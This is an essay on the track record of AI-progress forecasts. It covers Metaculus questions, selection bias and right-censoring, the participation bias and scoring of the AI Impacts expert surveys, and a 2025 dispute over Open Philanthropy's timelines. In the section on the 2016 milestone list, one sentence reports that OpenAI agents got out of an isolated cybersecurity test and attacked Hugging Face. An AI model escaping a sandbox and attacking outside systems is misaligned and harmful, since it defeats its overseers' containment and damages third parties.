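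Muehlhauser accepts part of the familiar story. He thinks the hype about AI was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, when some of the founders believed that human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. He objects to the exaggeration that comes from quoting Simon without his context and Minsky through Darrach. In his view, few experts after about 1973 talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. As part of his evidence, he notes that the collection has only three individual predictions from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. The gap could mean that experts had grown cautious, since people who expect nothing soon tend not to publish dates, but it could also mean that the collectors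 missed some predictions. The histories he read are better evidence of caution.

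## AI questions on Metaculus that had not yet resolved

A forecasting website avoids many of the gaps that affect old books and magazine articles. Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people forecast future events, stores each forecast when someone makes it, along with the exact question and the rules for settling it. The record therefore includes sceptics who give an event 5% as well as enthusiasts who give it 95%. But nobody can score forecasts on a question until it has an outcome, and many AI questions are about events that are years away.

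### From opening to resolution

Any user can propose a question, and moderators help edit the proposals and choose which to publish. According to Metaculus, each question has an opening date, a closing date after which users can no longer submit forecasts, and a date by which its author expects an outcome. The answer may be yes or no ("Will X happen by 2030?"), a number, or a date ("When will X happen?"). For numbers and dates, forecasters spread their probability over a range. The site combines the forecasts on each question into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

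An administrator resolves a question when events have met its criteria or have conclusively failed to. Metaculus promises that all questions will resolve, but not by a particular time, and it describes the listed resolution date as "often nothing more than an approximation".

A question can also end without an answer. Administrators resolve it as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened. Since April 2023, they have annulled it if the facts are clear but the question was badly specified or relied on an assumption that turned out to be false. Before then, "ambiguous" covered both cases. Neither kind of question counts towards anyone's score. For example, 118 people forecast on the Metaculus question *Before 2024, will Iran possess enough fissile material to make a warhead?*, and their forecasts dropped out of the track record when the site annulled it.

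A user who withdraws a forecast, however, is still scored for the days it stood. Under this rule, the builder who took back his June promise in April would still be judged on the months before April.

The track record therefore contains only questions that received an answer. It leaves out questions that are still open, are overdue, or ended as ambiguous or annulled.

### Six of seven came early

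In July 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, examined all 259 AI questions he could find on Metaculus, 169 from the site's main AI category and 90 from a separate AI section. For each question he took the community prediction a quarter of the way through its life. That way he counted each question once and avoided its last days, when the answer is often obvious.

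Of the 259 questions, 41 were date questions, and seven of these had resolved. Six of the seven events came earlier than the community expected, and five came before the 25th percentile, the date by which the community gave the event a one-in-four chance of happening. Dillon didn't accept these seven questions as evidence that AI progress had outrun the forecasts, because questions about distant events are likely to have resolved by now only if they resolved early.

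### Forty-one perfect forecasts

An invented example shows how strong this effect is. Let 41 date questions open on the same day. In each, the waiting time is exponential, which means that the chance of the event happening in the next month is the same however long people have already waited. The median wait is 10 years. The forecasters know all this and enter exactly the right distribution, so their forecasts are perfectly calibrated: events to which they give 25% happen 25% of the time. The share of questions that have resolved after t years is, on average:

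F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/10)

After three years, F(t) is 0.188, which corresponds to about 8 of the 41 questions. F(t) doesn't reach 0.25 until 4.15 years, so all eight events came before their 25th percentile. Half of them came within about 1.4 years. Anyone who looked only at these eight would conclude that the forecasters' estimate of 10 years was far too long.

The distortion takes decades to fade. After 10 years, half the questions have resolved, all of them before their medians. After 20 years, three quarters have resolved, two thirds of them early. If "early" replaces "right" in the retention formula, r₀ is zero for the first 10 years because no late event can have been recorded yet.

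Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for data such as the lifetimes of patients, corrects for this by including the open questions. Each open question in the example is right-censored, which means we know only that its event took more than three years. If the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the estimated rate is the number of events divided by the total waiting time across all questions, and the median wait is 0.693 divided by that rate.

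| | Events | Years of waiting | Estimated median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved questions only | 8 | 11.6 | 1.0 year |
| All 41 questions | 8 | 11.6 + 33 × 3 = 110.6 | 9.6 years |

(The second estimate is slightly under 10 because the expected number of events is 7.7, and the table rounds it up to 8.)

Real questions open at different times and have different forecasts. A scorer can add up the probabilities that forecasters gave to each question's event happening by today. If the forecasts are calibrated, this sum is the expected number of events, and she can compare it with the number that happened.

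### Dillon's count of all 41

Dillon did a rough version of this. He had only the quartiles of each forecast, so he sorted the 41 date questions into four groups by how likely the community had thought they were to resolve by the time of his study. The last column of the table shows the number of questions in each group multiplied by the lowest and highest probability in that group.

| Community's probability of resolution by then | Questions | Resolved | Expected if calibrated |
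|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 | 0 to 7.5 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 | 3.75 to 5 |
| Total | 41 | 7 | 5.75 to 16 |

Seven events is near the bottom of the range. The shortfall comes from the last group, where the community was most confident and only two of five events had happened. Dillon concluded that the forecasters had, if anything, been too sure that things would happen. He put little weight on this conclusion, partly because commenters on one of the open questions in that group argued that it should already have resolved, which would raise the count to three of five.

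His groups also show which questions had had time to be late. The 34 questions in the first two rows had not yet reached the community's median date, so any that resolved had to be early. Four did, out of six early resolutions in total. Of the other seven questions, two resolved before their median date, one resolved after it, and four were still open and therefore already late. Two were thus early and five late, where calibrated forecasts would give three or four of each. Seven questions prove very little, since a fair coin gives two heads or fewer in seven throws 23% of the time. But these seven don't suggest that events came sooner than forecast, and they lean slightly towards events coming later.

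### Questions with a deadline

Dillon also scored 41 resolved yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. (It is a coincidence that there were 41 of these too.) The community's probabilities added up to 17.5 developments, and 11 happened. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been about 2.5%. But one slow year can make many AI questions resolve "no" together, so they are not independent and the true chance is higher. When Dillon used the 25th percentile of the forecasters' probabilities instead of the median, the expected number was 13.7 and the chance of 11 or fewer was 25%. He described the results as weak evidence that people expected too much too soon.

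Some of the shortfall came from the wording of the questions. In one case a system had met the technical requirement, but nobody had submitted the result to a journal, which the question also required. In others, performance on a test had not improved, apparently because nobody had tried to improve it. Such questions count against the optimists, although they are weak evidence about what AI could do.

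Dillon thought that the selection problem did not apply to yes-or-no questions, which is nearly right when deadlines are short. When they are long, a question such as "Will X happen by 2036?" can resolve "yes" on any day but usually has to wait until 2036 to resolve "no", so a scorer who collects resolved questions today will find too many that resolved "yes". Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe this fault in tests of AI forecasting programs. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one collection, and at least 10% in another, could only have been included because they had resolved early. A program that knew when the testers had assembled the questions could work out those answers without forecasting. They propose keeping only questions for which the tester could by now have checked every possible answer, which is simpler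 than survival analysis but discards more data. Dillon's yes-or-no questions all ran for less than a year, half of them for 77 days or less, so the effect was probably small. It would also have increased the number of developments that happened, which makes the shortfall harder to explain away.

On the 16 numerical questions, by contrast, eight outcomes showed faster progress or less safety than forecast, and eight went the other way. Only two outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecast range, where about eight should have fallen, and both were about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic. The forecasters were overconfident about the numbers but did not lean towards predicting fast or slow progress.

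### Overdue and annulled questions

After Dillon published his study, the person who wrote many of the unresolved questions told him he planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks. Eighteen months later, Dillon added a note that this had not happened. He had asked again a few months after the promise but got no reply.

Dillon's results were based on 64 resolved questions (seven dates, 41 yes-or-no and 16 numerical), so 40 more would have enlarged his sample by over 60%. It is hard to know which way they would have moved the result. Suppose 20 of them were yes-or-no questions with the same average probability as the others. If the forecasts were calibrated, about 8.5 of the 20 developments would be expected to happen, but 15 would have had to happen to make up the existing shortfall. That would be a lot, but a scorer can't rule it out without looking up the answers.

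Overdue questions also undermine survival analysis, which assumes that the event in an open question has not happened yet. If the event took place two years ago and nobody resolved the question, the method counts two extra years of waiting, which makes progress look slower than it was.

Annulled questions leave a smaller gap. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions and that about 30% of its yes-or-no questions resolve "yes". Of 100 finished questions, 92 would have an answer, and about 28 of those would be "yes". Depending on how the other eight would have resolved, the share of "yes" among all 100 would be between 28% and 36%.

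Annulment can still favour one answer. Metaculus warns that some questions have no clear way to resolve "no", so they can realistically end only as "yes" or annulled. If administrators accepted the "yes" cases and annulled the rest, every wrong forecast of "yes" would disappear. Metaculus gives this bias as a reason for annulling such questions.

The 8% covers all subjects, and the rate for AI may well be higher because the terms are so hard to define. Sempere mentions in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that a fellow forecaster knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI in use.

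### Which AI questions to count

In March 2023 an outside analysis highlighted the community prediction's average Brier score on Metaculus's track-record page, which was 0.237 for the category "artificial intelligence" and 0.126 for the site as a whole. Always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25, so the community seemed to be doing little better than guessing on AI questions.

Metaculus (2023) replied in May that this category held only a small part of the site's AI questions. Its staff combined four AI categories, which gave 64 resolved yes-or-no questions and a score of 0.207. They also argued that even a perfect forecaster will score near 0.25 if the questions are hard enough. Someone who correctly gives an event 40% can expect a score of 0.24. In Metaculus's simulation, perfectly calibrated forecasts with the community's probabilities scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.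 The staff concluded that the score was far better than "near chance".

The larger sample is the better one, and the simulation shows that 0.207 is compatible with good calibration. But calibrated forecasts can still be nearly useless, like a forecast of 50% for heads on every coin toss. Always saying 50% is also easy to beat when most questions resolve "no", as Gilbert showed with Finley's tornadoes. If 30% of the 64 questions resolved "yes", the usual share on Metaculus, someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, about the same as the community. In Dillon's sample that person would have scored 0.197, slightly better than the community's 0.203. On yes-or-no questions about AI, the community's forecasts may have been little more informative than knowing how such questions usually resolve.

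The community did better on questions about numbers and dates. Metaculus scored 88 of these, averaging the Brier score over every question of the form "Will the answer be below x?". The community got 0.096, and someone who spread their probability evenly over the permitted range would have got 0.172. Any date questions among the 88 are affected by right-censoring, though, because Metaculus could only score those whose events came soon enough. Here, leaving out the unresolved questions probably makes the community look worse than it was.

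The dispute was about which resolved questions to include, and both samples left out all unresolved ones. In March 2023, 50 of the 199 questions in the narrower category had resolved, or 25%, compared with 44% across the site. Metaculus could measure the community's accuracy one year before resolution on only 13 yes-or-no questions in that category, and three years before resolution on only one. The community scored 0.292 on that question, worse than a coin flip, but one question is too few to support any conclusion. Judging a timeline forecast for 2040 requires a track record at ranges of ten years or more, which the platform did not have.

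### The Open Philanthropy tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on a more systematic set of AI questions. They covered test scores, computing power, numbers of research papers, the market value of technology companies and similar topics, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

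The 69 forecasts showed no overall lean towards fast or slow progress, but the separate categories did. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. They overestimated computing power and the number of papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated the economic measures. About 70% of the forecasts did better than an even spread over the possible range. That share is less modest than it sounds, because even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two times in three.

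Most of these questions asked what some number would be on a fixed date. Such a question resolves on that date whether progress has been fast or slow, so right-censoring doesn't select for early events as it does with "When will X happen?". The 69 should be fairly representative of the questions that came due first, but they may be a poor guide to the later ones. Most of the forecasts came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Prieto thought the period since then already felt different. He found no sign that accuracy was worse at horizons of about two years than at under one, but his data did not include the longest questions.

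Some of the other 42 questions could not have resolved by 2023. Sempere lists one about the number of papers on language processing up to January 2030 and another about software's share of the American economy at the end of 2030. Metaculus had deliberately mixed six-month questions with ones that looked more than two years ahead. The rest may have been ambiguous, annulled or overdue, but there seems to be no published breakdown. The total is also uncertain, since the tournament's own page, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress*, lists 90 questions. The tournament rules took account of ambiguity only for prizes. To win one, a participant had to forecast every question in a round except any that turned out ambiguous.

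No later study seems to have checked how Metaculus's forecasts about AI turned out, although many more of the questions must have resolved since 2023. Its newer work is mostly about AI as a forecaster. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, which compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of the site's users and a group of selected forecasters on questions from many fields.

The closest recent check on forecasts about AI looked at a different group of forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that the website AI Digest ran for that year. According to the summary in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. All the questions concerned a single year,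 so they could be scored soon, but a list like this, fixed in advance by a research group, can't test forecasts for 2040 either.

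## Expert surveys and the questions and people they left out

A survey can collect forecasts from people who would never have published one, as Michie's did in 1972. AI Impacts' comparison suggests that forecasts of human-level AI are somewhat later in surveys than in public statements. But a survey covers only the people who reply and the questions they are asked. Both limits affect the longest-running series of such surveys, which Katja Grace has led at AI Impacts since 2016.

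### Invitations and replies

AI Impacts sends its surveys to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. It used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and has used six venues since 2023.

| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 1,650 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

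The number of invitations in the first row is an estimate based on the response rate in blogger Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), published in the magazine *Asterisk*. The second row comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 addresses, and the table leaves out the 1,607 that failed. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) and seem to include every address. If 8% of those addresses failed, as in 2023, the response rate was about 11%.

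AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so any forecasts about 2025 became public after that year was over. Of the 2,052 people who answered, AI Impacts removed almost a quarter because it had invited them by mistake, which left the 1,580 in the title.

The surveys' main question is when "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will be feasible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. In the fourth survey, the year was 2042.

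Some people are missing from these surveys because nobody invited them. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the fourth survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the six venues. The response rate doesn't measure this gap, which would remain even if everyone invited had responded. If the missing researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the survey's dates are later than they would be with those researchers included. Portfolio also cites an expert panel that provides some indirect evidence for this, since its median member expected much less progress than the heads of the leading labs did. But lab heads have investors to convince, and their staff may not share their forecasts.

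### Tests for participation bias

A low response rate doesn't by itself bias a survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and about 10% was normal for lists of over 20,000 people, so 15% is unremarkable. As with lost forecasts, bias arises when people with different views drop out at different rates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. The disputed result was a median 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable. Such a bias could arise, for example, if worried researchers were keener to take part.

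AI Impacts had tried to prevent this. It described the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, paid respondents, and sent many reminders. It also checked for bias in several ways.

The survey team looked up the demographics of many people who had not replied. Most groups had responded at similar rates, but women responded at about 66% of the average rate and people with an undergraduate degree from Asia at 84%. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up about one in ten of those invited, so equal participation would have raised their share by only three or four percentage points. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in the preprint of the 2023 results that people who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. If half of the people invited had studied in Asia, weighting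 the answers to correct for their lower response rate would bring the average date forward by only about a year.

AI Impacts also checked whether people left when they saw the questions about extinction. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. AI Impacts infers that few people avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction. The evidence that few people left partway through is solid, but the inference is weaker, because people who had already started had a payment as a reason to finish.

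The most persuasive test includes only respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so campaigners did not produce the overall median. But mildly worried people could still have been more willing to reply than unworried ones. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so two groups with rather different views can easily share a median of 5%.

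The tests can't rule out a bias that depends on opinion alone, because public records don't show what a researcher thinks about extinction. On one version of the question, 51% of the 2023 respondents gave extinction or a comparable disaster at least a 10% chance. If people with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share was 34%. With no assumption about the people who didn't reply, it could be anywhere from 8% to 93%. The ends of that range are absurd, but only judgement excludes them. There is even less evidence about this bias in the forecast dates, because AI Impacts aimed most of its checks at the answers about risk.

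### What the 2016 list contained

The 2016 survey included 32 narrower milestones in addition to the question about all human tasks. Several were tasks that language models later became known for: writing a high-school history essay, writing simple Python programs such as a sorting algorithm, and answering factual or open-ended questions. The list also covered translation, transcribing speech, reading a text aloud, composing a hit song and proving publishable theorems. Eight of the 32 were about games.

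No item covered when AI would draw a picture from a written description, predict the shape of a protein or work on a large software project. There was also no item for a single system that could do many of the listed things, although that range is what made ChatGPT useful.

In 2023 AI Impacts added seven tasks. Four were computing work: building a payment website, adapting a language model, replicating a machine-learning paper, and finding and patching a security flaw. The others were writing a machine-learning paper, solving a famous open problem in mathematics, and wiring a house. The security task was a late addition that turned out to matter. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face, according to SMARTmania's article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Nobody had asked the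 2016 respondents when AI would be able to do such a thing, so it would be unfair to count the lack of a forecast as a miss on their part.

Choosing the right survey questions in advance is hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, for example, that language models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

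### Alexander's scoring of the 2016 forecasts

In 2023 Alexander went through all 32 milestones and compared the year in which AI had reached each one, as best he could tell, with the experts' median forecast. He concluded that their forecasts as a whole had been "just right". His table marks 11 milestones as reached and 21 as still open. Sorting the entries by the dates he gives produces this count:

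| | Early | On time | Late | Not yet overdue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | 6 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Still open | – | – | 5 | 16 |
| All 32 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Of the 11 milestones that had been reached, twice as many came early as late. Those alone would suggest that the experts had been too cautious, but including the five overdue milestones reverses that conclusion. The overdue milestones were to beat the best StarCraft players, beat the best Angry Birds players, beat novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, fold laundry, and handle telephone banking as well as a person.

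Alexander counts six milestones as early and six as late, but by his own dates eight were late, one of them by only half a year. Two of the early milestones are also doubtful, because he marks transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video as reached in this table but as open in his tables for the 2022 survey. If both were still open, the count is four early and eight late.

On the other hand, Alexander may have wrongly counted some milestones as late. AI Impacts defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year if it chose to, but he recorded whether anyone had done it. In 2020, a well-funded lab might have been able to beat the Angry Birds champions but chosen to work on other things.

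Most of the milestones reached earlier than predicted involved language or code, while three of the five overdue ones were games. The experts' dates were too late for the first group and too early for the second, and these errors roughly cancelled in the total. With fewer games and more questions about writing and programming, the same experts would have looked too cautious.

### The same questions in 2022

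AI Impacts asked experts about the milestones again in the summer of 2022. This time, by Alexander's count, nine had happened earlier than the experts expected, and none on time or late. The zero is again a result of right-censoring. The earliest of the new median dates was 2024 and he was writing in 2023, so no milestone could yet have been on time or late.

The nine early cases are better evidence, but some of them involve milestones that AI had already reached, which AI Impacts kept on the list so that the surveys would match. For instance, the program Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. Such an answer shows that people didn't know the state of the field or were confused by the question, not that a forecast failed.

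Alexander therefore looked separately at five milestones that, according to the judges he relied on, ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. The experts had expected them to take four to ten years. Picking out these five again selects for early events, so a fair comparison has to include all the milestones that were open at the time. There were about 28, most with a median wait of around five years. If waiting times were exponential, as in the Metaculus example, each would have had a 3.4% chance of arriving within three months, so about one of the 28 should have arrived by then, but five did. Because one product reached all five, they are closer to a single surprise than to five independent ones, but the respondents do seem to have expected slower progress than occurred.

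### Doubts about consistency

The 2022 results made Alexander suspicious of the 2016 ones. AI Impacts had asked for the same information in different ways, and the answers didn't agree. For one image-recognition task, experts asked when AI would have a 50% chance of doing it said 2020, while experts asked for the chance that AI could do it by 2026 also said 50%.

The gap was far larger for human-level AI. The date for machines that can do every task was 2061, but AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and that date was 2138 (Grace and colleagues now give 2136). An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The original paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), gives median answers for full automation of labour of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance, which look like rough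 impressions. The difference has persisted, and in the 2024 survey the dates were 2042 and 2098.

Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds sensible. They say "six years" to mean that a problem is hard but manageable, in 2016 as much as in 2022. If AI then solves the problem in 2023, the 2016 forecasters look far more accurate than the 2022 forecasters, although both used the same method. He tested this by checking how far each forecast date had moved in the six years between the surveys. The dates would not have moved if experts had kept to a fixed year, and would have moved by six years if they had always named the same number of years. The median shift was three years.

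The headline date, by contrast, barely changed across three surveys over six years, so the predicted wait shortened as time passed. The dates were 2061, 2060 and 2060, the second of which Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, based on researchers they contacted for the first time in 2019. Between 2022 and 2023, the date then moved 13 years earlier. Mostly different people answered each time (only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016), but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues had similar views to those from the original two. Most of the drop was therefore probably a real change in researchers' views, and ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

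### The milestones in 2026

Alexander marked the list three years ago, and nobody seems to have publicly scored all of it since. By the end of 2026, the median dates from the 2016 survey will have passed for 28 of the 32 milestones. The exceptions are publishable theorems, the Putnam mathematics competition for students, a best-selling novel and deciphering an unknown language from a Rosetta Stone. By Alexander's marks, 20 milestones would then count as late. He marked 17 of these as still open, and AI has almost certainly reached some of them since.

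The experts AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics competition in 2051, and those it surveyed in 2022 expected this in 2027. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, above the best human result. If the company's own report is correct, the 2016 forecast, which nobody could have judged right or wrong in 2023, was about 26 years too late.

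The 2016 list doesn't cover some of the newer evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models now do better than PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The closest items on the list were about factual questions that people can look up on Google.

### Cotra and Piper's request

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, and the journalist Kelsey Piper argued in an essay, *Language models surprised us*, that most experts had not expected the progress of 2022 and 2023. They cited the 2022 survey and forecasting contests on test scores. In one contest, forecasters in 2021 expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was about 50%.

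The contest result is harder to dismiss than a list of milestones reached early. It measured a score on a fixed date, which avoids right-censoring, and it agrees with the Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. But it only supports a claim about language models and tests. The experts surveyed in 2016 had been too optimistic about how soon AI would master Angry Birds and laundry.

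Cotra and Piper asked experts to register forecasts for the next two years, because otherwise anyone could claim afterwards that they had predicted what happened, or that nobody had. People have since made such forecasts more often, and some have quickly proved wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

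Registering a survey preserves forecasts only on the questions someone chose to ask. Epoch AI explains that the AI Digest survey for 2025 helps track a particular view of the future, in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities and to serious risks. Its questions are useful for testing that view, but if the next important development is something else, the survey may have no forecast of it.

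## Forecasts kept private before ChatGPT

Registering forecasts in advance, as Cotra and Piper proposed, only helps with people willing to publish them. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people who worked on AI risk shared their timelines with colleagues, noted them in private files or mentioned them at closed meetings. Some have since reported that they had expected human-level AI much sooner than forecasts published at the time predicted. In December 2025, a dispute about Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was largely about how much such reports should count as evidence.

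### Yudkowsky's charge

The dispute began on 20 December, when Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, set out an accusation he had been making in private and asked people to refute it. The accusation concerned Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time), especially its Oxford branch. He believed that they had bad AI timelines and greatly underestimated the risk of AI ruining humanity. He also thought that these beliefs controlled the funding, and that the people who held them promoted them at the expense of saner views.

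He pointed to two reports by Open Philanthropy staff. In the first, known as Bio Anchors, Cotra estimated in 2020 how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. She based the estimate on biological quantities, such as the computation that all animal brains performed during evolution, and projected when someone could afford that much. Her median estimate was 2050. In the second, Joe Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the organization's view and that MIRI, which he co-founded, should expect funding decisions to be based on it.

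He wanted one of two kinds of evidence from before ChatGPT: that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had held real power over substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Private disagreement among staff and forum posts by mid-level employees would not count. Much of what people offered in reply could be true without meeting this demanding test.

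Some replies questioned the word "bad". The commenter titotal pointed out that neither human-level AI nor ruin has happened, so nobody can yet say whose forecasts were wrong. Matthew Barnett thought a median of about 2050 was still reasonable for AI as Cotra had defined it, though his own median was around 2045.

### Whether a 30-year median governed the grants

The most detailed reply on LessWrong to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* came from a researcher who had worked at CHAI, a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded. He accepted that, if one had to ascribe beliefs to Open Philanthropy in about 2020, they would be a median AI timeline of around 30 years and a 10% risk of ruin. But he thought these figures had little effect on its grants for technical research, because people almost always prefer to act on the possibility that AI comes soon, since their work can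 have more influence in that case.

A commenter called Buck wrote that many staff had median timelines under 30 years and put the risk above 10%, and that most of the AI safety funding, as far as he could tell, was aimed at such scenarios. He also cited a 2016 document in which Karnofsky gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and said that without this belief he would have given the subject lower priority.

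A funder can have a long median timeline for AI and still focus on short timelines. Suppose the funder's median is 30 years, but they give AI a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years and think a grant would do five times as much good in that case. The early scenario contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 to the grant's expected benefit and the later one contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so more than half of the expected benefit comes from the early scenario.

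The person who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, almost certainly Karnofsky, made a similar argument in the same discussion. He said he had spent a lot of time thinking about what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. He also thought that people with the shortest timelines had often favored worse decisions, such as doing less work on policy. In his view, a grant could be good or bad regardless of how good the forecast behind it was.

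Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that a funder who says AI is probably many years away, but pays for some papers just in case, will get papers that do more harm than good, partly because researchers know what their funder wants to hear. The CHAI researcher, however, recalled that someone at Open Philanthropy had once refused to give him their opinion when he asked, because they didn't want grantees to adopt it. If such refusals were common, the organisation kept some of its staff's forecasts private to protect grantees' independence.

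These replies weaken the claim that funding decisions were based on a 30-year median, but the best evidence for them is what Karnofsky wrote in 2016 rather than anyone's account of what the staff thought. Open Philanthropy's grant write-ups from before ChatGPT would be a better test because they are dated and give reasons.

### Documents and memories

The claims about earlier timelines differ greatly in how well anyone can check them.

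| Forecast or view | Date | Made public | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: at least 10% within 20 years | 2016 | 2016 | Published text |
| Oxford researchers' median dates | 2017 | December 2025 | Ord's record of the exercise |
| Short timelines at a confidential talk | 2018 | December 2025 | One listener's memory |
| Davidson's model | By December 2021 | About January 2023 | A colleague's account of a spreadsheet |
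| Many staff below 30 years | Before ChatGPT | December 2025 | Buck's memory |

The second row comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who told Yudkowsky that he had run an exercise with eight people, most of them well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute. Each drew a curve showing the probability of AGI by each year, without seeing the others' curves. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value was 2034, then 17 years away, which was also Ord's own date. Only two of the eight medians were more than 30 years away, so a 30-year median was not typical of this Oxford group. But the group didn't decide Open Philanthropy's grants. Ord's remark that the dates have "held up well" is also premature, because only the first of them has passed.

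The day before, William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, had given Ord's 2017 median from memory as 15 years. Ord's record shows that MacAskill was out by two. That is a small error, but without the record nobody would have known its size. MacAskill also recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy had expected AI in 10 to 20 years, and that people around it generally had shorter timelines than Cotra's report. There is no similar record to check that against. (He added that his own timelines in 2017 had been wrong. People have less reason to invent an admission like that than a claim of foresight.)

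Another recollection appears to have been inaccurate. Yudkowsky wrote that a group advertised as superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, had given a 1% chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter assumed he meant a tournament on existential risk and looked up its report. The superforecasters' 5th percentile for the date of an AI gold was 2025, which means they gave at least a 5% chance of it happening by then.

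The fourth row is *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, which Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published about two months after ChatGPT came out. His model built on Bio Anchors but took into account that AI would speed up AI research before it became transformative, and it gave considerably shorter timelines. A cynic might suspect that Open Philanthropy had held the report back until such timelines were respectable. Someone who had worked on the model's engineering replied that its basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, that Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and checking the results, and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT. The CHAI researcher added that two months would be remarkably fast for a large organisation to notice a change in public opinion, reverse its strategy and polish a long report.

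A long review is a more likely explanation than deliberate secrecy. Even so, anyone who had collected Open Philanthropy's published timelines in November 2022 would have found its longer estimates and missed this one, because a forecast still under review is missing from the public record just as a secret one is.

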